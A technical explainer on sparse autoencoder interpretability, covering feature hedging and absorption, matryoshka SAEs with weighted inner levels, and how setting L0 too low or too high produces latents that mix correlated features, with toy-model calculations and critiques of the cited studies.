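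This matters most for the claim that no SAE reached zero, because the value at 65,536 latents is small and an unfair comparison might account for some or all of it. It casts less doubt on the difference between narrow and wide dictionaries, since the same kind of error would affect both. The effect might not be equal, though, because a narrow dictionary probably concentrates more on the directions in which the activations vary most. A fairer control would replace the random directions with 64 latents from a separately trained SAE. Those latents would tend to lie in the same parts of the space but would not have influenced the old latents.

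Hedging degree also ignores the direction of the movement. Under hedging, an old latent should lose its positive or negative component of the new feature, but the projection has the same length whether that component shrinks or grows. In an extreme case, a new latent could take over an old latent's feature while the old latent switched to a different one. This swap would count as a large amount of hedging even if the old latent had been clean before. The case study avoids this problem by looking specifically for a loss.

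### Cost, the choice of N and independent tests

Measuring hedging degree takes a lot of compute. With the settings Chanin and colleagues used, each existing SAE needs two further training runs of 250 million tokens, one with the new latents and one without. They list this compute requirement as a limitation, along with the small range of their tests, which stop at 65,536 latents and models with about two billion parameters. Decoder pairwise cosine similarity, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later proposed for detecting a wrong L0, can be computed from the finished decoder alone.

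The result also depends on N. For a BatchTopK SAE with 8,192 latents, hedging degree rises until N is about 250. It must eventually fall, because with 2,304 new latents pointing in independent directions, both projections would capture all of every change and hedging degree would be exactly zero. Chanin and colleagues chose 64 because it is small compared with the 2,304 dimensions of the activations but large enough to average out the peculiarities of individual latents. A value therefore has little meaning without its N, and because the published curve covers only one SAE, it does not show whether different SAEs would rank the same at another N.

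No independent replication of these measurements appears to have been published by October 2026, and the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists the *Feature Hedging* paper as a preprint without peer review. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) checks for hedging in SAEs trained on the small language model Pythia-160m, but defines it differently, as a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder. The median cosine between the two was 0.94 for the latents examined at one layer. That result does not rule out hedging in the original sense, since the tied latent in the toy model has a cosine of exactly 1 and still blends the two features.

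Hedging degree also hasn't been checked against known features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, argues that a sound measure of SAE quality should agree with the truth where it is known, and should barely change when only the random seed does. The paper audits six measures, but not hedging degree. Its results are a reason for caution about any untested measure. At some settings, scores on spurious correlation removal, an established test that uses latents to remove a bias from a classifier, were negatively correlated with the true quality of the SAEs.

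Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide a suitable testbed in *SynthSAEBench*, with synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features that include correlations, hierarchies and overlapping directions. They recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, so most features have no latent. Training one SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end GPU. A researcher could widen such an SAE by 64 latents and compare its hedging degree with how much of each missing feature the old latents actually lost, then repeat the measurement with the correlations and hierarchies switched off. If hedging degree stayed well above zero, something other than correlated features would be contributing to it.

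## Nested dictionaries: setting hedging against absorption

A wide dictionary reduces hedging because more features get a latent of their own, but it makes absorption worse. A matryoshka SAE trains narrow and wide dictionaries together, with each narrower one nested inside the next. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduced this design to prevent absorption, which it does well, but the narrow inner dictionaries hedge. Chanin and colleagues propose giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss, so that hedging and absorption roughly cancel.

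### How the nesting works

The latents have a fixed order, and the designer chooses several sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ = L. The first m₁ latents form the smallest dictionary. The first m₂ latents form the next one, which contains the smallest, and so on up to the full width L. The encoder computes every latent's value once, as in an ordinary SAE. The decoder then makes a separate reconstruction for each level, and training minimises the sum of the losses:

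Σₘ (‖a − âₘ‖² + λSₘ) + αL_aux

Here âₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and the decoder bias, and Sₘ is the sparsity penalty on those latents.

For their main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2b, with inner levels of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, and the last 34,816 contribute only to the full one. This encourages the early latents to represent general features that help on many inputs. In a similar SAE with 36,864 latents, about 22 of the 32 latents active on an average token were among the first 2,304.

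The hierarchical pair from the toy model, in which the child is active on 5 per cent of inputs, shows why nesting discourages absorption. Suppose the inner level contains only the parent's latent. Under full absorption, that latent does not fire when the child is present. The full dictionary still reconstructs those inputs equally well, but the inner level reconstructs nothing, so its squared error on them is 2 instead of the 1 it would be if the parent's latent fired. This raises the inner level's average error over all inputs from 0.05 to 0.10.

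Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption in Gemma-2-2b using latents for a word's first letter. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The matryoshka SAE explained 70 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 72 per cent for the BatchTopK SAE. Training with five levels was about 50 per cent slower.

### Why the inner levels hedge

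The inner loss also favours hedging, because an inner level on its own is a narrow SAE. The smallest level in Bussmann and colleagues' SAEs has 2,048 latents, which is in the range where Chanin and colleagues found much higher hedging degrees in ordinary SAEs. Chanin and colleagues did not report hedging degrees for matryoshka SAEs, so their claim that nesting worsens hedging in language models rests on the comparison with ordinary SAEs and on toy models.

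The outer levels pull the parent's latent in the opposite direction:

| Fault | Child's component in the parent latent's encoder | Child's component in its decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Positive | Positive |
| Absorption | Negative | None |

Hedging makes the parent's latent fire more strongly when the child is present, and absorption makes it fire more weakly. If the two effects are equally strong, they cancel in the encoder, so the encoder direction has no component of the child, but they do not cancel in the decoder.

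Protecting the inner levels from the outer ones might therefore be a mistake. Bussmann and colleagues tested this protection by stopping the outer losses' gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights, from reaching the inner latents. This version absorbed less at low L0 but did worse on sparse probing, and its reconstructions preserved less of the language model's ability to predict text. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a public release of SAEs for three Gemma models, kept the gradients because some pressure towards absorption had moderated the hedging in toy models. Bussmann and colleagues' results are consistent with that explanation, but stopping gradients also prevents the inner latents from adapting to help the full reconstruction, which could lower the scores by itself.

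### A weight for each level

The balanced version of the loss multiplies each level's loss by a coefficient βₘ:

Σₘ βₘ(‖a − âₘ‖² + λSₘ) + αL_aux

If every coefficient is 1, this is the usual matryoshka loss. If the coefficient is 1 for the full dictionary and 0 for all inner levels, it is the loss of an ordinary SAE. Stopping the gradients corresponds to an infinitely large inner coefficient, because then only the inner loss affects the inner latents.

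Chanin and colleagues tried this on a toy model with one parent feature and three child features, all at right angles in 50 dimensions. The parent was active on 25 per cent of inputs, and each child was active 15 per cent of the time when the parent was. The SAE had four latents, with only the first in the inner level. With stopped gradients, the encoder direction of that latent gained positive components of all three children. With β = 0, it gained negative components. At β = 0.25 the two effects nearly cancelled, and the latents were almost clean.

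They started training from the correct solution so that the latents would keep the same order in every run. The experiment therefore shows that the balanced loss leaves a clean dictionary almost unchanged, but not that training from a random start would find one.

Chanin and colleagues give no formula for the balance, but the on/off gate used earlier for a single latent gives a rough one. Let p be the probability of a child given the parent, and w the amount of that child in the parent latent's decoder direction. Leave out the decoder bias and consider only inputs where the parent is active. The weighted inner error from this child is

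β[(1 − p)w² + p(1 − w)²]

The full dictionary also has a latent for the child. When the child is present, this latent can supply whatever amount is missing. When the child is absent, it cannot remove the unwanted amount w, because latent values are never negative. The full dictionary's error is therefore (1 − p)w², and the sum of the two errors is lowest at

w = βp/(β + 1 − p)

With p = 0.15, the decoder contains 0.15 of each child when β is infinite, 0.08 when β = 1 and 0.03 when β = 0.25. Lowering β also reduces the amount of each child in the decoder, but some remains at any β above zero.

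For the encoder, let e be the child's component, which is the extra amount by which the parent's latent fires when the child is present. The inner error is lowest when e is about equal to w. An L1 penalty pushes e down, because the child's latent can carry part of the parent feature at a lower total cost. For small values, training approximately minimises β(e − w)² + λe, which gives

e = w − λ/(2β)

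The first term is hedging and the second is absorption. Even when they cancel and e is zero, w is still positive, so the latent can detect the parent cleanly but still add a little of the child when a researcher steers with it.

### Children that no single weight can balance

Chanin and colleagues point out that equal probabilities for all the children are unrealistic. They changed the three probabilities to 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5 and adjusted β by hand. The best value was about 0.17, which left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one.

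The rough formula predicts this pattern. Hedging grows with p, but the absorption term does not contain p, because the reduction in the penalty and the increase in the inner level's error both occur only when the child is present. The table uses β = 0.17 and λ = 0.012, a value chosen here so that hedging and absorption balance for the middle child.

| P(child \| parent) | Child in the decoder, w | Child in the encoder, e | What Chanin and colleagues observed |
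|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.003 | −0.032 | Slight absorption |
| 0.2 | 0.035 | 0 | Near balance |
| 0.5 | 0.127 | 0.092 | Slight hedging |

Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate coefficient for each latent. But a single coefficient for the parent's latent would not solve this example, because that latent has three children that need different values. Each parent-child pair would need its own coefficient, and a large dictionary has many such pairs.

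Cancellation also works only for hierarchies. If two features are merely correlated, there may be little or no absorption to offset the hedging. If they are anti-correlated, hedging is already negative, so a further negative push would make the blend worse. A lower β still reduces these blends by weakening the inner loss that produces them.

### Balancing an SAE for Gemma-2-2b

Chanin and colleagues then trained balanced BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b for 500 million tokens. The SAEs had k = 40 and levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. Choosing five coefficients separately would require a large search, so they set the outermost to 1 and made each inner coefficient a fixed multiple of the next one outward. A multiplier of 0.75, for example, gives coefficients of about 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1 from the innermost level to the outermost. For each multiplier, they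 trained ten SAEs with different random seeds.

| Measure | What it tests | Effect of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | How often a first-letter latent fails to fire and a more specific latent takes over | Still good at 0.75 |
| Feature splitting | Whether one concept, such as a first letter, is spread over several latents | Best near 0.75 |
| Sparse probing | How well the single best latent detects a labelled concept | Best near 0.75 |
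| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier | Best near 0.75 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents rids a classifier of a bias, such as using gender to predict profession | Better at higher values |

They also built a sparse probing test for parts of speech, such as prepositions and plural nouns. These concepts are very general, so they are parents of many others, which should make them especially vulnerable to both hedging and absorption.

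On three of the measures, a multiplier near 0.75 beat both the ordinary SAE and the usual matryoshka SAE. This is reasonable evidence that equal weights are too high for the inner levels, at least when those levels are as narrow as 128 latents. The result is unlikely to be due to a single lucky run, since there were ten seeds. However, all the SAEs came from one layer of one model. The measures show that the latents became more useful, but they don't establish that hedging and absorption cancelled inside them.

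The SCR result is harder to explain, because TPP extends the same idea to several classes and the two measures should agree. Chanin and colleagues do not fully understand why they differ. Bussmann and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they weighted each level by the number of latents it adds, which would be close to a multiplier of 0.5 with their usual five levels. Compared with equal weights, this weighting improved the language model's predictions from the reconstructed activations but worsened absorption and SCR, so they kept equal weights.

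More inner weight can't always improve SCR, though, because Bussmann and colleagues' version with stopped gradients, the extreme case of inner weight, also scored worse on it. SCR itself may be part of the problem, since it did so badly in Chanin's later audit. Chanin also reports a problem with TPP, so the sparse probing result is better support for a multiplier of 0.75 than SCR or TPP.

### Later tests and variants

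Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested a matryoshka SAE with equal weights on SynthSAEBench, their synthetic testbed. Although its smallest level had only 128 latents, its latents matched the true features better than those of any other SAE they tried and were also the best detectors. The harm from hedging in the inner levels evidently did not outweigh the benefits of nesting on this data, in which about two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies.

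At low L0, the matryoshka SAE's performance dropped because many latents almost stopped firing. The usual auxiliary loss trains these latents to reconstruct the full dictionary's error, which is much smaller than an inner level's error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each level its own auxiliary loss, which revived some but not all of the latents.

Fixed levels also don't prevent absorption between a parent's latent and its child's latent when both first enter at the same level, because every reconstruction then includes either both or neither. Randomly chosen levels would separate any such pair at some training steps. Chanin trained a version that draws new sizes between 64 and 32,768 at every step. Bussmann and colleagues had also tried random sizes and found that they performed similarly to fixed ones, with slightly lower scores on sparse probing and SCR.

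Some theoretical arguments for nesting assume that hedging does not occur. Zhang and colleagues analyse a matryoshka SAE whose smallest level has one latent, and acknowledge that they need an extra assumption to ensure that this latent points along the parent feature. In the toy model of hedging, a lone latent points partly towards the child.

*SAE++* (2026) criticises the sharing of latents and proposes separate directions for each level. An error in a shared early latent affects every larger dictionary that includes it. A theorem in the paper shows that, for the same number of individual errors, sharing therefore gives a total error at least as large as separate directions do. But sharing could reduce the number of individual errors, because it lets the outer losses correct a hedged inner latent.

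Correlations within a level may also cause trouble. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduces Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what remains of the activation. According to the summary in *Tree SAE* (2026), this method recovered the hierarchy in a toy model with correlations both within and between levels, while BatchTopK and matryoshka SAEs could not fully reconstruct the data. But on SynthSAEBench, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations best and recovered the true features poorly, so their better reconstruction in the toy model is weak evidence of cleaner latents.

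### Nested SAEs in public releases

*a bunch of matryoshka saes* uses the same five level sizes as the balancing experiment. The first 128 latents were expected to represent the most frequent concepts, and the paper gives the example of a latent that tracks prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, though "very noisily". It warns that hedging may spoil such latents, but does not test whether hedging caused the noise in this one.

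For Gemma-2-2b, the release also includes SAEs trained with "snap loss", which switches from squared error to plain distance partway through training. Plain distance favoured the clean latent in the one-latent calculation for the hierarchical pair, so the switch might reduce hedging. The developers noticed little practical difference. At layer 12, SAEs trained with and without snap loss both explain 72.6 per cent of the variance, although explained variance does not measure how clean the latents are.

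Google DeepMind (2025) adopted matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, a much larger suite covering Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explains that the aim was to reduce absorption. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) still list it as an open question whether matryoshka SAEs help resolve feature splitting.

They also used the early latents of these SAEs to initialize models that span several layers. In one such model, the decoder directions stayed fairly similar to their initial values throughout training, so if the early latents had hedged, some of their blended directions could have carried over into the larger models.

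## L0 set too low: why reconstruction rewards mixed latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso study a low L0 separately from a narrow dictionary by giving an SAE exactly one latent per feature but letting slightly too few latents fire. The latents then mix correlated features. As in single-latent hedging, positively correlated features are mixed in with a positive sign and negatively correlated features with a negative sign, and this mixing lowers the squared error.

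### Five features and a slightly low L0

The smallest experiment has five features at right angles in 20 dimensions. Each is active on 40 per cent of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, f₀, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with each other. If this is the correlation between the features' on/off states, f₁ is active on 64 per cent of the inputs that contain f₀ and 24 per cent of those that don't.

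A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained another with an L0 of 1.8, which forces it to leave out about one in ten feature activations. They started it at the correct solution so that any change had to come from the loss. The latents for f₁ to f₄ each gained a positive component of f₀ and no component of one another. When the correlation with f₀ was −0.4 instead, these latents gained a negative component of f₀.

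Further runs kept L0 at 1.8 and varied the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5. The latents mixed features more when the correlation was stronger, and did not mix them at zero correlation. Lowering L0 also increased the mixing. Below 1.7, only 15 per cent under the true L0, the latents were so deformed that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could hardly match them to features.

They repeated the experiment with features whose directions overlap slightly, as they would in a language model. The pattern was the same but noisier. They had to use an L0 of 1.9 because 1.8 now damaged the SAE too much to analyse. This suggests that overlap makes an SAE more sensitive to a low L0.

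### Fifty features

A larger toy model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them. The activation probabilities fall in a straight line from 0.345 for the most frequent feature to 0.05 for the rarest, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the true L0 as 11. (Those probabilities add up to only about 9.9, so the procedure for drawing correlated features presumably makes them a little more active than their nominal rates.)

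With 50 latents, the SAE recovered every feature at an L0 of 11, but at an L0 of 5 every latent mixed features together. The latents for the most frequent features were the most mixed.

*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, an online post about a similar experiment, suggests why frequent features are damaged most. A frequent feature would otherwise use a latent on many inputs, so mixing it into other latents frees more places among the active latents than mixing in a rare one. The post's toy model has 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. When one feature, f₀, is active, each of the other 19 is twice as likely to be active. At an L0 of 4, the SAE mixed f₀ into all the other latents, which let it reconstruct f₀ without a separate latent. The latents for f₁ to f₅, the most frequent of the other features, were visibly damaged. At an L0 of 3, the damage extended to f₁₀.

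Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also combined a low L0 with a narrow dictionary by training SAEs with 25 latents on the 50-feature data. The right L0 for such an SAE should be 7.6, the true L0 of the 25 most frequent features. The latents were cleanest near that value, but they still weren't clean because the 25 missing features caused hedging. At lower L0s, they were much more blended.

### The correct dictionary has the higher error

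To test whether the loss itself is lower for the blended latents, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a ground-truth SAE for the 50-feature model and restricted it to an L0 of 5 without changing its directions. On 100,000 synthetic activations, this SAE had an MSE of 4.88, while the SAE trained at that L0 had an MSE of 2.73.

The second figure is about what one would expect. An input has 11 active features on average but only five active latents, so the ground-truth SAE leaves out six features. If strengths average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the six weakest add about 0.8 each to the error, for a total of 4.8. The trained SAE also has five active latents but uses them to reconstruct part of the missing features.

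This comparison is a little unfair to the ground-truth SAE, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define it with all biases at zero. A trained SAE can learn a decoder bias, which supplies the average of what the active latents leave out. Under the same assumption about strengths, a ground-truth SAE with the best possible decoder bias would have an error of roughly 4. The bias would then account for somewhat less than half of the gap. The rest is still large and has to come from the latents' directions.

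Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction quality against L0 and preferring the design with the higher curve. In the 50-feature model, this plot wrongly ranks the trained SAE above the ground-truth SAE at every L0 below 11. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAE explains more than twice as much of the variance as the ground-truth SAE, although its latents hardly resemble the features. A researcher who relied on the plot at these L0s would reject a training method that found the right dictionary in favor of one that blended features.

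The plot does not have this fault at the true L0, at least when features are orthogonal, because the ground-truth SAE then reconstructs the activations perfectly. But nobody knows the true L0 for a language model, so a researcher can't tell which part of the curve to trust. If one SAE design reconstructs better than another at an L0 of 50, it may have found better features, or it may have mixed features in a way that reduces reconstruction error more.

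A separate result in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also counts against using reconstruction to measure correctness. In synthetic tests, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. This result does not single out L0 as the cause, but it shows that an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the right features. The ground-truth comparison is stronger evidence against relying on the plots, because it shows that having the right features can make reconstruction worse.

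### A proof with two features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that a low L0 favours mixing. Their Theorem F.1 covers two features at right angles and an SAE with two latents, a tied encoder and decoder, and no biases. Only one latent may fire on any input. If the two features are ever active together, the SAE with the lowest expected MSE has latents that mix them.

The proof fixes the second latent at f₂ and lets the first vary between the two features:

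l₁ = αf₁ + (1 − α)f₂, rescaled to length 1

Here α is the share of f₁, so the clean latent has α = 1. In their worked example, f₁ is active alone on 40 per cent of inputs, both features are active on another 40 per cent, and neither is active on the remaining 20 per cent. Every active feature has strength 1. The squared errors on the two kinds of non-zero input are

f₁ alone: (1 − α)² / (α² + (1 − α)²)

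both: (1 − 2α)² / (α² + (1 − α)²)

With clean latents, the error is 0 when f₁ is alone. When both features are present, only one latent fires and the other feature is missing from the reconstruction, so the error is 1. The expected loss is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

With α = 0.6, the first latent is slightly wrong when f₁ is alone, with an error of 0.308, but reconstructs the pair almost perfectly, with an error of 0.077. The expected loss is 0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077, or about 0.154. Moving the first latent further can lower the loss only to about 0.153, at α ≈ 0.62.

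The example is less general than it looks, because f₂ never appears alone. Once the first latent has α = 0.6, its value is about 1.39 when both features are present, against 1 for the second latent. The first latent therefore fills the only active slot on every input, and the second never fires. This leaves one latent to reconstruct a parent and a child, which is the same calculation as for single-latent hedging.

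### When the second latent can move too

The theorem is about the SAE with the lowest loss, and in training both latents can change. Suppose the first latent stays at f₁ and the second moves to

l₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

When f₁ is alone, the first latent has value 1 and the second about 0.71, so the first fires and reconstructs the input exactly. When both features are active, the second latent has value √2 and the first has value 1, so the second fires and also reconstructs the input exactly. The expected loss is zero, compared with 0.154 for the mixed solution in the proof.

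The theorem's conclusion still holds, since the best SAE has a latent that mixes the two features. But that SAE has one latent for f₁ alone and another for f₁ and f₂ together, rather than a latent for f₁ with some f₂ mixed in. Because f₂ appears only with f₁, this is also full feature absorption. Here the limit of one active latent causes this, rather than an L1 penalty, and the absorption lowers the reconstruction error.

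If f₂ also appears alone, two directions must reconstruct three kinds of input, so the loss can't reach zero. When all strengths are 1, the best solution gives a clean latent to the feature that is more often alone and mixes both features in the other latent. Suppose f₂ is alone on 10 per cent of inputs and the other two probabilities stay at 40 per cent each. The best second latent then has about 0.88 parts of f₁ to one part of f₂. Its expected loss is about 0.047, while clean latents would still have a loss of 0.4.

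Toy models often vary the strengths of features to discourage absorption. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* does this with a standard deviation of 0.15. The variation works when L0 is high enough, because two clean latents can then match any pair of strengths exactly, while a composite latent can match only one ratio. It does little to prevent composite latents when L0 is too low. If only one latent may fire, the composite's average error on a pair is about 0.02, compared with about 0.85 for a clean latent.

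The idea of composite latents predates the theorem. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find true features*, considered an SAE with three latents trained on data with two frequent features that often appear together and one rare feature. A sparsity penalty could lead the SAE to use one latent for each frequent feature alone and the third for their combination, leaving out the rare feature. A reader replied with a toy run in which the SAE learned none of the individual features. In Till's version, the encoder needs negative weights to keep the two single-feature latents from firing on the combination. An SAE that keeps only the largest latent values does not need those weights, because the composite latent has a higher value and displaces the other two.

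### Why a clean dictionary does not stay clean

Theorem F.1 leaves open whether training would ever leave the clean solution, since a low minimum somewhere else might be out of reach. Theorem F.2 addresses this for any number of features and any number K of active latents. The SAE is still tied and has no biases, and K applies to each input separately, as in a TopK SAE. The theorem starts from the clean dictionary and tilts one latent, i, slightly towards another feature, f_j:

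l_i = (f_i + εf_j)/√(1 + ε²)

The tilt matters only on inputs where latent i fires. With mᵢ and mⱼ for the strengths of the two features, the error along their directions depends on what latent j does:

| Input on which latent i fires | Squared error | Slope at ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| f_j is active but its latent does not fire | (mⱼ − εmᵢ)²/(1 + ε²) | −2mᵢmⱼ |
| f_j is active and its latent fires | ε²(mᵢ² + mⱼ²)/(1 + ε²) | 0 |
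| f_j is absent | ε²mᵢ²/(1 + ε²) | 0 |

When the SAE leaves f_j out, even a small amount of it in latent i recovers some of the missing part, and the gain is proportional to ε. On the other inputs the tilt does harm, but only in proportion to ε², which is much smaller when ε is small. If A is the event in the first row, the slope of the expected loss at the clean solution is

−2 · P(A) · E[mᵢmⱼ | A]

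This is negative whenever A has nonzero probability, so the clean dictionary is not a local minimum. Training will move away from it no matter how rarely f_j is left out.

How far latent i moves toward f_j depends on how often it fires when f_j is present but the SAE leaves f_j out. Suppose all strengths are 1, latent i fires without f_j on 29 per cent of inputs, and it fires with f_j present but left out on 1 per cent. The loss is then lowest at an ε of about 0.034. If the SAE left f_j out more often, the best ε would be larger, which fits the finding that the blend grew as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7.

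The theorem's condition can also hold when L0 is not too low. Event A can occur for some pair if any input has more than K active features, and some inputs can exceed K even when K equals the true L0, because the true L0 is an average. For example, if five independent features are each active 40 per cent of the time, the true L0 is 2, but about 32 per cent of inputs have more than two active features. By the theorem, a TopK SAE with K = 2 should mix features on such data even though its L0 is correct.

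A BatchTopK SAE mostly avoids this problem because its K is also only an average. All the toy experiments described here used BatchTopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to carry over to TopK SAEs because the two designs are similar, but the theorem suggests that TopK may need a K above the true L0 to learn latents that don't mix features.

### What decides the sign of the blend

The theorem does not match the experiments for anti-correlated or independent features. Strengths are positive whenever a feature is active, so mᵢmⱼ is always positive in event A, and the slope always favours adding some f_j. For an anti-correlated pair, A is rarer and the slope is shallower, but it has the same sign. In a remark after the proof, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that anti-correlated features reverse the direction and that this matches the negative blends in their experiments, but the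 reversal does not follow from the formula. The theorem predicts positive mixing for every pair that ever appears together with one of the two left out. This includes independent pairs, for which the experiments found no mixing.

The decoder bias probably explains this. The SAEs in the experiments subtract it from the activation before encoding and add it back at the end, but the theorem leaves it out, and including it changes the result.

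Suppose again that the latents are clean, and let b_j be the amount of f_j in the decoder bias. When latent j fires, its value is mⱼ − b_j, and adding the bias back gives exactly mⱼ. When latent j is off, the reconstruction always contains b_j of the feature, so the squared error is (mⱼ − b_j)². The best b_j is therefore μ_j, the average of mⱼ over the inputs on which latent j is off, counting mⱼ as zero where the feature is absent.

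Now tilt latent i towards f_j as before, and let zᵢ be its value at the clean solution, or zero if it is off. On inputs where latent j is off, the error for a small tilt is approximately

(mⱼ − μ_j − εzᵢ)²

The slope on each such input is −2zᵢ(mⱼ − μ_j). Where the theorem had the strength mⱼ, there is now its deviation from the mean. Inputs without f_j also count now, because on them the deviation is negative: the bias has already added too much of the feature, and a positive tilt would add still more. Averaged over all inputs, the slope is

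−2 · P(latent j is off) · Cov(zᵢ, mⱼ | latent j is off)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The sign of the blend thus follows the sign of the covariance.

This numerical check uses two features, each active on 40 per cent of inputs with strength 1. It assumes that the SAE leaves out one in ten activations at random, the rate needed for an L0 of 1.8 in the five-feature model, and that the correlation is between the features' on/off states.

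| Correlation | Both features active | Slope without a bias | Slope with the best bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25.6% of inputs | −0.046 | −0.025 |
| 0 | 16% of inputs | −0.029 | 0 |
| −0.4 | 6.4% of inputs | −0.012 | +0.025 |

A negative slope means that adding some f_j lowers the loss, and a positive slope means that subtracting some does. All three pairs should blend positively without a decoder bias, but including it gives the three signs Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed. The calculation ignores the encoder bias and describes only the first small step away from the clean solution, so it does not predict how large the final blend will be. Repeating the five-feature experiment with the decoder bias fixed at zero could test the explanation. If it is right, the negative blends should disappear and uncorrelated features should start to mix.

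The covariance in the formula covers only the inputs on which latent j is off, and this matters for TopK SAEs. BatchTopK in effect compares each latent with a common threshold, so the latents for two independent features fire independently and the covariance is zero. In a TopK SAE, latents compete for a fixed number of places on each input. With two independent features and K = 1, if f_j is active but its latent is off, latent i must have taken the only place. Among the inputs where latent j is off, latent i therefore tends to fire when f_j is active. This makes the covariance positive, so the two features should blend even though they are uncorrelated in the data. A toy experiment with TopK SAEs could settle this too.

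### How far the argument reaches

This kind of mixing requires inputs with several active features. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse SAEs without biases using an approximate loss that counts only inputs with exactly one active feature. On this loss, an SAE with the true features as its latents has no error if the features are at right angles and little if they overlap slightly, so mixing has little or no error to reduce.

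The two results are compatible because Tang and colleagues' approximation applies only when features are very rare. It requires each of n features to be active on at most one input in n, so the true L0 is at most 1. The toy models of low L0 have true L0s between 2 and 11, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's later experiments point to values around 200 for language models. Features co-occur at these L0s, and that co-occurrence, which Tang and colleagues' analysis leaves out, causes this fault.

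In the five-feature experiment, training leaves the clean solution when L0 is too low, as the slope predicts. But large SAEs may not end up where the loss is lowest, so the exact minimum for two features may not describe what training produces with thousands of features.

SAEs may not learn merged latents even when theory predicts that merging gives the lowest loss, as it does for two features in a parent-child pair. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 L1 SAEs on synthetic data with 256 features in 64 dimensions, varying the share of features that formed such pairs. None of the SAEs contained a merged latent, and none recovered all the features. They reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but most of their latents resembled no single feature. For half of the features, the best-matching latent typically had a cosine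 similarity of no more than 0.5 to 0.7. Doubling the training time for one setting changed almost nothing.

The latents in these SAEs were active about 10 to 28 times as often as the true features, so the results don't show the effect of a low L0. The latents could also still have been mixed, even though none counted as merged. Plascencia counts a latent as merged only if it lies very close to a combination of exactly two features, so a latent that blended ten would not count. The composite latent from the two-feature example would count, but the larger SAEs did not learn latents of that kind.

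## L0 set too high, or wrong for only some latents

An L0 that is too high also produces mixed latents, but fewer than an L0 that is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with an L0 of 18 on the toy model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. Some of its latents mixed several features, but many still matched a single one, whereas at an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture.

*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* uses a toy model with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. In an SAE with an L0 of 6, some latents were slightly wrong, and in one with an L0 of 8, most were badly wrong. Neither SAE had the regular pattern that appears when L0 is too low, where one frequent feature spreads into all the other latents. In another run, K fell slowly from 10 to 2. While K was too high, the latents for the ten rarest features were the worst, and at K = 5 all the latents were clean.

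### Why spare latents allow several solutions

The post's explanation is that a high L0 gives the SAE more than one way to reconstruct the data perfectly. Two features are enough to see how. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are at right angles and have strength 1 when active. Each is active alone on 30 per cent of inputs, and both are active on 20 per cent, so the true L0 is 1. A clean dictionary has the latents f₁ and f₂. Now consider another one:

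l₁ = f₁ − 0.5f₂

l₂ = f₂

This dictionary can also rebuild every input exactly, because f₁ = l₁ + 0.5l₂ and f₁ + f₂ = l₁ + 1.5l₂. But it needs two latents when f₁ is alone, which raises its L0 to 1.3.

If the designer sets L0 to 1, a BatchTopK SAE with this dictionary has to drop its smallest values, which are the 0.5s on inputs with f₁ alone. Each of those reconstructions then contains −0.5f₂, a squared error of 0.25, and the average over all inputs is 0.075. The clean dictionary has no error, so its loss is lower. At an L0 of 1.3 or more, both dictionaries have zero error, as does any other that subtracts a different amount of f₂ from l₁, so training can minimize the loss without reaching the clean dictionary.

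The mixed dictionary is still worse for a researcher. Steering with l₁ subtracts f₂, and l₂ fires on inputs that contain only f₁.

Adding f₂ to l₁ would not work in this example, because rebuilding f₁ alone would then require a negative amount of l₂. But if both latents may fire on every input, the decoder bias can shift the activations so that both latent values are always positive, and any two directions that don't lie on the same line will rebuild the data.

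The example also suggests why rare features are affected most. Subtracting f₂ from l₁ requires an extra active latent only when f₁ appears without f₂. If f₁ is rare, this seldom happens, so a small surplus of active latents allows many more such blends among rare features than among frequent ones.

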